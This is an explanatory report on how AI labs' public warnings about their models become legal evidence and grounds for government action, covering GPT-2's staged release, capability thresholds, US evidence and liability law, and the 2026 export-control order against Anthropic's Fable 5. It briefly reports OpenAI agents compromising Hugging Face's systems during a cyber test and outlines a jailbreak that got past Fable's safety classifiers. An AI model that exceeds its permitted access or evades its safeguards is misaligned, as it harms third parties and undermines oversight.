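# How AI labs' public warnings about their own models are used against them

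## What labs publish about the dangers of their models, and why

AI labs are the companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. For years they have repeatedly warned the public that their own products may be dangerous. They have said that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, or that the technology as a whole could end in disaster. Unlike drug makers, which list side effects because regulators require it, the labs began issuing their warnings voluntarily. Governments have since cited the warnings as grounds for restrictions, plaintiffs have used them in lawsuits, and competitors and political opponents have quoted them to discredit the labs.

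Here, a "danger claim" means a lab's public statement that its own model, or the technology it is building, could cause serious harm. Danger claims take five main forms.

In a staged release, a lab first gives a model to a small or vetted group because of its risks, then widens access later. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities of its new model, Astra, before other defenders did. Anthropic had similarly restricted its model Mythos earlier that year.

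A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. Labs define their thresholds in advance, in a published policy called a safety framework. For example, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyberattack ability in the company's framework.

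Labs also publish a system card with each major model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. In the 2023 card for GPT-4, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which compares eight system cards, singles out this candid admission.

Executives sometimes give a probability when they speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Publicly traded companies must also tell investors about material risks to their business, and the "risk factors" they list now include AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, warned in its annual report for 2018 that products using AI could raise ethical and legal problems and hurt its brands.

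These statements are all equally easy to quote, but the evidence behind them varies enormously. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models has 124 pages of test results and argument. Amodei's 25% is a personal guess, and a risk factor mostly concerns harm to shareholders.

### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is tiny by present standards. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in the post *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to release the largest version. OpenAI wrote that people could use such a model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It therefore released only a much smaller version and a technical paper,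 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so for a while and give the field time to discuss the issue.

The larger versions followed over nine months.

| 2019 | Size released (parameters) | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and sampling code |
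| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias; selected partners get the larger models |
| August | 774 million | Six-month report; a template contract for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a program for detecting GPT-2 text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles carry different figures.)

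The reaction was immediate and split. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", and said the only surprising thing about the research was the refusal to share it. The same magazine also published *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued against release because fake media had never been so easy to generate. Others accused OpenAI of trying to generate hype. Ryan Lowe, a researcher at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI, started a blog to write about the affair and addressed this accusation in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Lowe, 2019).

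OpenAI's February post mentioned "concerns" and an experiment but never used the phrase "too dangerous to release." That judgment came from the press, and it persisted. When the full model came out in November, The Next Web's headline was *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

In its closing post on GPT-2, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss spam and phishing, but had found no code for either and no actual cases. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught only about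 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the people who discussed misuse in online forums showed little technical understanding, and attributes their interest to the media attention that followed the first announcement. The warning, or at least the coverage it got, had apparently attracted some of the people it was supposed to keep away from the model.

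By then, withholding the model also offered much less protection. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other developers released larger models that autumn, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. The final delay therefore seems to have served more as a demonstration than as a safeguard.

OpenAI had warned that people could misuse the model. The absence of visible misuse after nine months of partial release is weak evidence about whether that warning was right or wrong, especially since the monitoring could not detect state actors. Staged release remained a recommended practice, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), though it works only while the lab keeps control of the model. In 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the files needed to run it, leaked 12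 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

### How capability thresholds work

In 2019 OpenAI had no defined threshold for judging whether GPT-2 was too dangerous. Safety frameworks now set such thresholds. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. The basic idea is that a lab promises to apply certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

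OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research), and sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, a High model could help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

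OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on a model. For each test, it has set in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The committee weighs all the evidence, so no single score decides the outcome. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the committee's recommendation.

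Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to take those industry-wide measures alone, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

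Some of these definitions are precise. Anthropic's research threshold, for example, is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its framework defines these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. In the short model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025, the company stated that the model had reached none of them. As Samadi points out, that statement means little without a separate report that explains the levels and the tests.

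### Why labs declare what they cannot prove

Labs often announce a threshold before they have shown that their model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a package of safeguards that includes filters against weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but had not determined that it could.

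Part of the explanation is that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a hardened browser, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or stopped too soon. Testers call the effort to draw out the most a model can do "elicitation", and OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what a model could do in the world.

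When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy, it explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing a test of knowledge does not show that a novice could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Laboratory trials with people might show this, but the one Anthropic supported had ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

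In that position, the lab has to risk either adding safeguards it doesn't need, which would cost money and annoy some users, or leaving out safeguards it does need, which could, on its own account of the risk, lead to deaths. Anthropic found that it could put ASL-3 in place by itself at reasonable cost, which made precaution an easy choice. It doubts that this will be true of the safeguards that stronger models would need.

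On August 7, 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. As *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes, OpenAI immediately set strict new security rules for work on Astra and put a significant number of jobs on hold until they met them. (A two-week pause in training had a different cause. OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.) By September 1, experts had watched Astra build a complete attack on a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account, and OpenAI declared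 that the model met the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later with added safeguards.

In Astra's case, the answer turned out to be yes within a month. For biological weapons, Anthropic was still describing a "zone of ambiguity" nine months after Opus 4. Doubt also does not always lead a lab to declare that a model may have crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, while admitting that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. "Cannot rule out" reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities, and each lab decides how much doubt justifies using the phrase.

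### Why labs publish at all

Labs most readily say that they publish these warnings because other people need them. OpenAI said it announced its doubts about Astra for the sake of the public and the security community, and it wants defenders to use such models to find flaws before attackers do. In 2019 it also hoped to give people time to adjust to a world in which text might be fake.

Labs also want to move governments. The GPT-2 post urged them to monitor the spread and progress of AI. Anthropic's plan went further. When a model reached one of its thresholds, the company would take the evidence to other developers and to governments and ask them to act too. By its own assessment this mostly failed, since a lab that is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold has a weak case for asking others to act. But other labs copied the frameworks themselves, and lawmakers in California, New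 York and the European Union drew on them. Anthropic also had an internal reason to publish, because a public commitment makes it harder for a growing company to let safeguards slip when a launch is due.

Another reason to publish is to build trust. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosure reassures outsiders partly because it gives them a record against which to check a developer's later claims and conduct. They also acknowledge that a lab may attract regulators' attention by admitting that it runs models with little human oversight.

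Commercial motives are harder to establish, but it would be naive to ignore them. OpenAI ended both its first and last GPT-2 posts by saying it was hiring. When a lab says its model can defeat well-protected systems, security customers learn what they would be buying. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 safety documents from three AI companies and concluded that such texts build the companies' legitimacy and present them as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. A close reading of the wording cannot establish what the writers believed, and a warning can be both sincere and good for business, which is partly why the charge of hype has been so hard to prove or dispel.

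Finally, the law now requires some of this publishing. Securities law has long required companies to disclose risk factors, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A sentence that researchers read as a careful statement of doubt can be taken in court as a confession. A lab that keeps quiet for that reason leaves defenders and regulators uninformed, and if harm follows, it may have to explain why it gave no warning of a danger it knew about.

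## How a published warning becomes legal evidence or grounds for government action

Suppose a lab releases a model in March with a system card containing the sentence "We cannot rule out that the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon." In November, after weeks of conversations with the model, a man with no scientific training makes a toxin and poisons a dozen people. Real labs publish warnings very similar to this one.

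The victims may sue the lab for negligence or selling a defective product. A state attorney general may accuse it of deceiving customers, investors may claim it misled them, and a federal agency may restrict the model. All of them would quote the March sentence, but its legal value under US law would differ for each.

### What a quotation is worth at each stage

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs can quote almost anything because the rules of evidence don't yet apply. If the lab asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs disclose too little about their testing for outsiders to establish liability when something goes wrong. A published warning can help the plaintiffs avoid dismissal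 because it gives them something concrete to plead. If the case goes forward, they can demand internal documents, and they already know from the warning which test results to ask for.

Before a jury can hear the sentence, the judge has to admit it as evidence. The federal rules, which the U.S. Courts publish, set a low bar for relevance, requiring only that evidence have "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. But the judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. The March sentence would pass that test easily, but Amodei's 25% guess, for example, might fail it in a case about one toxin, because it would frighten the jury and explain little.

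Even then, the jury may decide that the warning doesn't prove much. Many cases also end before a jury hears them. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) says that the best-known early chatbot suit reportedly settled before any appeals court could rule on the legal questions.

### Why the hearsay rule does not keep the sentence out

Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts an opposing party's own statements.

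Lawyers call such a statement a party admission, a misleading term because the speaker need not have admitted anything. *Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* recounts that the rules committee dropped the word "admissions" in 2011 for that reason. A statement can qualify even if it did the speaker no harm at the time, so a system card that the lab wrote to reassure people counts too.

The committee based this treatment on the adversary system rather than on any belief that such statements are reliable. A lab has little basis to object that it couldn't cross-examine the speaker when the statement is its own. Plaintiffs don't have to show that the statement is trustworthy or that the speaker had firsthand knowledge, and they can use statements of opinion as well as fact.

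The rule reaches well beyond official publications. It covers anyone the company authorises to speak on a subject, and any employee who speaks about their own work while they still have the job. It also covers company records, whether or not anyone meant to publish them. A lab that cuts the March sentence from its system card but leaves the same doubt in an internal memo has therefore not kept it from a jury, unless a privilege protects the memo. (California, where several of the largest labs are based, has a narrower rule for its own courts. There the company must have authorised the person to speak for it.)

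A committee note to the Federal Rules of Evidence gives a statement made after employment ends as an example of one that doesn't count against the employer. That would include a warning from a researcher who resigned before making it public. The researcher can still testify, and if the testimony conflicts with the warning, the warning can serve as proof of what it asserts under an amendment that the Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April and that takes effect on December 1. Before the amendment, the witness had to have made the earlier statement under penalty of perjury.

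The plaintiffs often won't need any of this. If they offer the March sentence only to show that the lab knew of a possible danger, it isn't hearsay, because they aren't relying on its truth. They could use a rival lab's warning in the same way if they can show that the defendant had read it.

The lab itself cannot use the party-admission rule to put its own words before the jury, according to a guide from Indiana University. But if the plaintiffs read out only the March sentence, the lab can insist that the jury also hear whatever else fairness requires, even if it is hearsay. This helps the lab a great deal if the next paragraph describes filters that stopped nearly every request about weapons.

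So the jury would very probably hear the sentence. But it proves less than it seems to, because the lab admitted only that it had a doubt, not that the model helps novices.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the victims must prove that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries.

The law generally holds people responsible only for harms they could have foreseen. The March sentence is strong evidence that the lab could have foreseen the poisoning, because it described the kind of person, help and weapon involved eight months before the crime. It would also be difficult for the lab to argue, as defendants sometimes do, that a stranger's crime relieves it of responsibility, since the lab had described that crime in advance.

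The date of the system card also helps the victims. Courts are wary of using a later document to prove earlier knowledge. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Mississippi case in which a 1975 engineering standard could not, by itself, prove what was widely known in 1974. A card published on release day avoids this problem because it is evidence of what the lab knew at the time.

AI companies have mostly not disputed that their models' dangerous misbehaviour was foreseeable. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself against a claim about such misbehaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it; the developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. A lab's published warning is therefore strongest as evidence of foreseeability, which the lab may not dispute.

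Whether the lab took enough care is a harder question. One classic test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

If an attack would do $10 billion of damage and an extra filter would have prevented a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the lab should have been willing to spend up to $1 million a year on the filter. If the risk was 1 in 100, it should have been willing to spend up to $100 million. The phrase "cannot rule out" in a warning is compatible with either risk. To show that the lab should have added the filter, the victims would need the test results behind the warning and an expert to explain them.

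The lab's other publications may be more useful to plaintiffs. Hurwitz and Lu, who surveyed a fairly small set of reported decisions, place system cards among the "quasi-standard" documents that lawyers will use to argue about what competent developers do. Courts tend to treat a company's internal standards as relevant but not decisive. If a company departs from its own safety practice and this increases the risk, plaintiffs can use the departure as evidence of negligence.

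If the lab had promised to add a weapons filter whenever it could not rule out this kind of help, and then released the model without one, the March sentence would prove that the condition for adding the filter had been met. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs can recast even aspirational public statements as a duty that a company set for itself. But to show that a voluntary programme created a legal duty, plaintiffs typically also have to show that someone relied on it or that it increased the risk.

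The sentence is weak evidence of causation. The victims must show that the man would probably have failed, or done less harm, without the model. The chat logs are far better evidence of what happened in November than the lab's fears in March. If the logs show that he learned nothing he couldn't have found in a library, the claim probably fails, however alarming the system card was.

The law firm Anderson Kill lists three kinds of defect in product liability claims: the maker built the product incorrectly, designed it incorrectly, or sold it without adequate warnings. The March sentence is mainly relevant to design, because it shows that the lab had a reason to look for a safer design. But it is still unsettled whether an AI model is legally a "product", and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty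 or defect for AI.

The victims may also seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. They typically have to show that the lab consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. The published warning helps show that the lab knew of the risk, and Ramakrishnan warns that a company exposes itself in this way when it compiles a record of its product's risks.

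A published warning does not show disregard for the danger. A presentation from George Mason University (2026) gives examples of companies that had to pay punitive damages, including some that knew of a danger and failed to warn of it, and some that failed to study it properly. A lab that ran the tests and published its doubts has both studied the danger and warned of it. Its position would be much worse if the victims found emails in which staff asked for a better filter and executives refused because it would delay the launch.

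### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general have similar powers under state law. The FTC (2016) considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their decisions about a product. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

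A warning alone is an unlikely target, because a lab that admits to a danger is not promising safety. The reassurance that usually comes with the warning is riskier. Suppose the March card continued, "We have therefore installed filters that block requests for help with weapons." If the lab had quietly switched those filters off for some customers to save money, it would have made a false statement about its own practice. Since 1983, the FTC has listed failure to perform promised services as an example of deception. The lab may also be at risk if it installed the filters but never checked that they work. Hurwitz and Lu describe a federal case in Maryland in which the judge let experts testify that a seller had promoted its compliance with a safety standard without testing for it.

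The warning can also discredit the lab's advertising. If the lab's website called the model "safe for everyone", a warning in the system card would show that the lab had reason to doubt this. The lab would reply that it had disclosed the doubt, but one line deep in a technical document doesn't necessarily correct the impression left by an advertisement.

This route is weak for the March sentence itself. Few people choose a chatbot based on whether it might help a stranger make a toxin, so the statement may not be material. The FTC's authority here also covers only commercial speech, and the lab would argue that a system card is closer to a research report. Statements about children's safety are much easier to challenge, since parents plainly care about it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over what it had told consumers on that subject, according to Neely (2026),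 in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*.

### Action by government agencies

To restrict a model, an agency needs a statute that authorizes it to act and, usually, a record of evidence and reasons that will hold up in court. It doesn't have to convince a jury, and the record can generally include hearsay. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most challenges to federal agencies, a judge asks whether a decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the judge checks whether the agency considered the important factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice, not whether it made the best decision.

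The March sentence is most powerful as grounds for government action. The victims have to prove that the model probably helped the poisoner, but an official whose job is to prevent attacks can often act on a possibility, and the lab, which knows the model best, has stated that possibility in writing. The agency may not need to run its own tests. To challenge the agency's action, the lab would have to argue that the government was irrational to believe the lab's own warning.

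Courts defer even more on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave weight to the executive's assessment of the facts in that area, partly because officials have to act on incomplete information. Congress has also exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a lab subject to them can't bring the usual challenge to the agency's reasoning.

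The lab still has some arguments against a restriction based on its warning. Courts decide for themselves what a statute allows, and the Constitution forbids officials from using their powers to punish a company for its opinions. The warning is also a decent reason to require a weapons filter but a much weaker reason to ban the model. If rival models are just as capable, the lab can ask why the agency restricted only the company that published its doubts. Where the ordinary standard of review applies, the agency would also have to address the safeguards described in the system card that contains the warning.

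### When the warning protects the lab

If someone accuses the lab of hiding the danger, the March sentence is a good defence. A university that bought access to the model, for example, could hardly complain that nobody had told it about the risk. The poisoning victims are in a different position because they never used the model or read its system card, and no warning would have deterred the man who poisoned them.

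Even when customers sue, a warning does not always protect the lab. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 decision, *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug maker's duty as a continuum that runs from a warning, to a stronger warning, to keeping the drug off the market if it is too dangerous for anyone to use. By that reasoning, a lab can use its warning to rebut the charge that it kept quiet, but not the charge that it should never have released the model. A very alarming warning may even strengthen the second charge.

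Evidence of care is more useful there. OpenAI, answering a wrongful-death suit in 2025, cited its published safety scorecard as proof that its model had passed thorough testing. It is unclear how much this would impress a jury. In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) expect disclaimers to get little attention at trial, while plaintiffs tell a simple story about a company that knew people would trust its product and chose speed over safety.

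Warnings give a company more protection against investors' claims. A shareholder who sues for fraud must generally prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the shareholder lost money as a result. If the company had warned of the same danger that later came about, the shareholder will struggle to show that it misled anyone.

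Congress strengthened this defence in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The act contains a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company is not liable in a private suit over a forecast if it identified it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make the results differ. (Without such cautions, the investors can still lose, because they must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.)

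Suppose the lab is publicly traded and forecasts that its revenue will double. It also warns that the government may restrict its main model, because the lab can't rule out that the model helps novices make weapons. If the government does restrict the model and revenue falls, the safe harbor probably protects the forecast. A vague warning that "AI involves risks" probably would not have been enough, because courts look for warnings specific to the business.

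The safe harbor doesn't cover statements about the present, such as "our model has not reached the threshold", or cases brought by the government's securities regulator. It also excludes initial public offerings, so a lab can't rely on it when first selling shares to the public. Investors in an offering can sue over an important misstatement in the registration documents without proving that the company knew it was false. Clear cautions still help in those cases, because judges had developed a similar defence, called "bespeaks caution", before Congress created the safe harbor.

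A warning also has to be up to date. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet for warning that security problems might occur when, according to the investors, it had already discovered one. Likewise, the "cannot rule out" in the March sentence is honest only if the lab doesn't yet know the answer. If a trial in February had shown that novices succeeded with the model's help, the university could say that the lab had misled it after all, investors could sue over a half-truth, and the poisoning victims would have much better evidence that the lab consciously disregarded the risk.

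## The 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The controls lasted 18 days. The US government had never used export controls to limit access to an AI model before. Anthropic had spent two months telling the public that models of this kind were dangerous, and within hours some people said it had brought the order on itself.

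### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic limited access to 12 partners, all American technology or financial companies whose systems supported critical infrastructure, and then about 40 more software companies (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Under this staged release, called Project Glasswing, the partners were to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers found them. By June, according to InfoQ (2026), Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

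Anthropic held Mythos back because of its hacking abilities. The model found unknown vulnerabilities even in open-source code that human experts had examined for decades, and it could combine several into a complete attack without help. Anthropic also judged at the time that no existing safeguards against misuse were sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it had better safeguards. The warning was well founded, since the UK government's AI Security Institute found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, The Next Web (2026) reported.

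Trouble began when Anthropic tried to expand the group from roughly 50 companies to 120, a plan the White House opposed, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told the government it had added about 50 more. One of these was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which the administration suspected of having ties to China. SK Telecom said the suspicion had no basis. Anthropic cut off the carrier's access at the government's request days before the June order, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable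 5 was released.

### The launch on June 9

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation, and when they detect a request about cybersecurity or biology, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, they pass the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions. It released Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, only to the Glasswing partners.

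In its launch post, Anthropic again warned that "Mythos-class models have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but said the new safeguards were strong enough for a general release. As evidence, it reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than a small piece of it. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and that preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible.

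According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew the launch was coming. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times without hearing an objection. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. No law required that approval. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 set up voluntary testing and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Anthropic launched before the testing process was in place, which The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests added to officials' frustration.

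### Amazon's call and the shutdown

Amazon, a Glasswing partner, is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested, and supplies much of its computing power. Days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable into providing security information that its safeguards should have blocked, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials during a call about another matter. They urged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat it posed to banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

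At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and worked on other companies' models too. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

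According to the Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

### The legal instrument

Governments usually impose export controls by writing a rule that applies to everyone who sells a given item. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can move faster by informing a single company in writing that it now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce does not publish these letters and had used them fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular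 Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national rather than particular customers.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to HEAL Security. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick named China and Russia. Bloomberg, which also saw it, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right because Lutnick stated the legal finding without the facts behind it.

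The letter shut down a whole product because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa uses the model in San Francisco, the company has exported it to India. Anthropic's foreign staff therefore lost access. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota points out that they included some of the people the company might need to fix the problem. Anthropic also had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality.

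The order's legal basis is doubtful. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal framework plausible on its face but separates three things Commerce might have been controlling. A model's weights fit the statute best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses Fable, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary customers. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they would help someone build a cyberweapon. Remote use of the running model is the hardest to bring under the statute. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that they do not already cover it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

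On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the act requires for emerging technologies, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. Anthropic could have tried to put similar questions to a judge, despite the limits on judicial review of export controls, but it complied and negotiated instead.

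### What set the government off

Officials and Anthropic agree that the Amazon report started the events of June 12. They disagree about what it showed.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's version of events on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails that separated Fable from the full abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks replied that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and said the administration had acted reluctantly.

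In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic (2026) answered that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* added a detail the first statement had left out: Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But Anthropic (2026) reported that every model it tried could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

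Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block much harmless security work, so that a small breach would not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had got past the classifiers only for harmless work of this kind. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the researchers had asked only what defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

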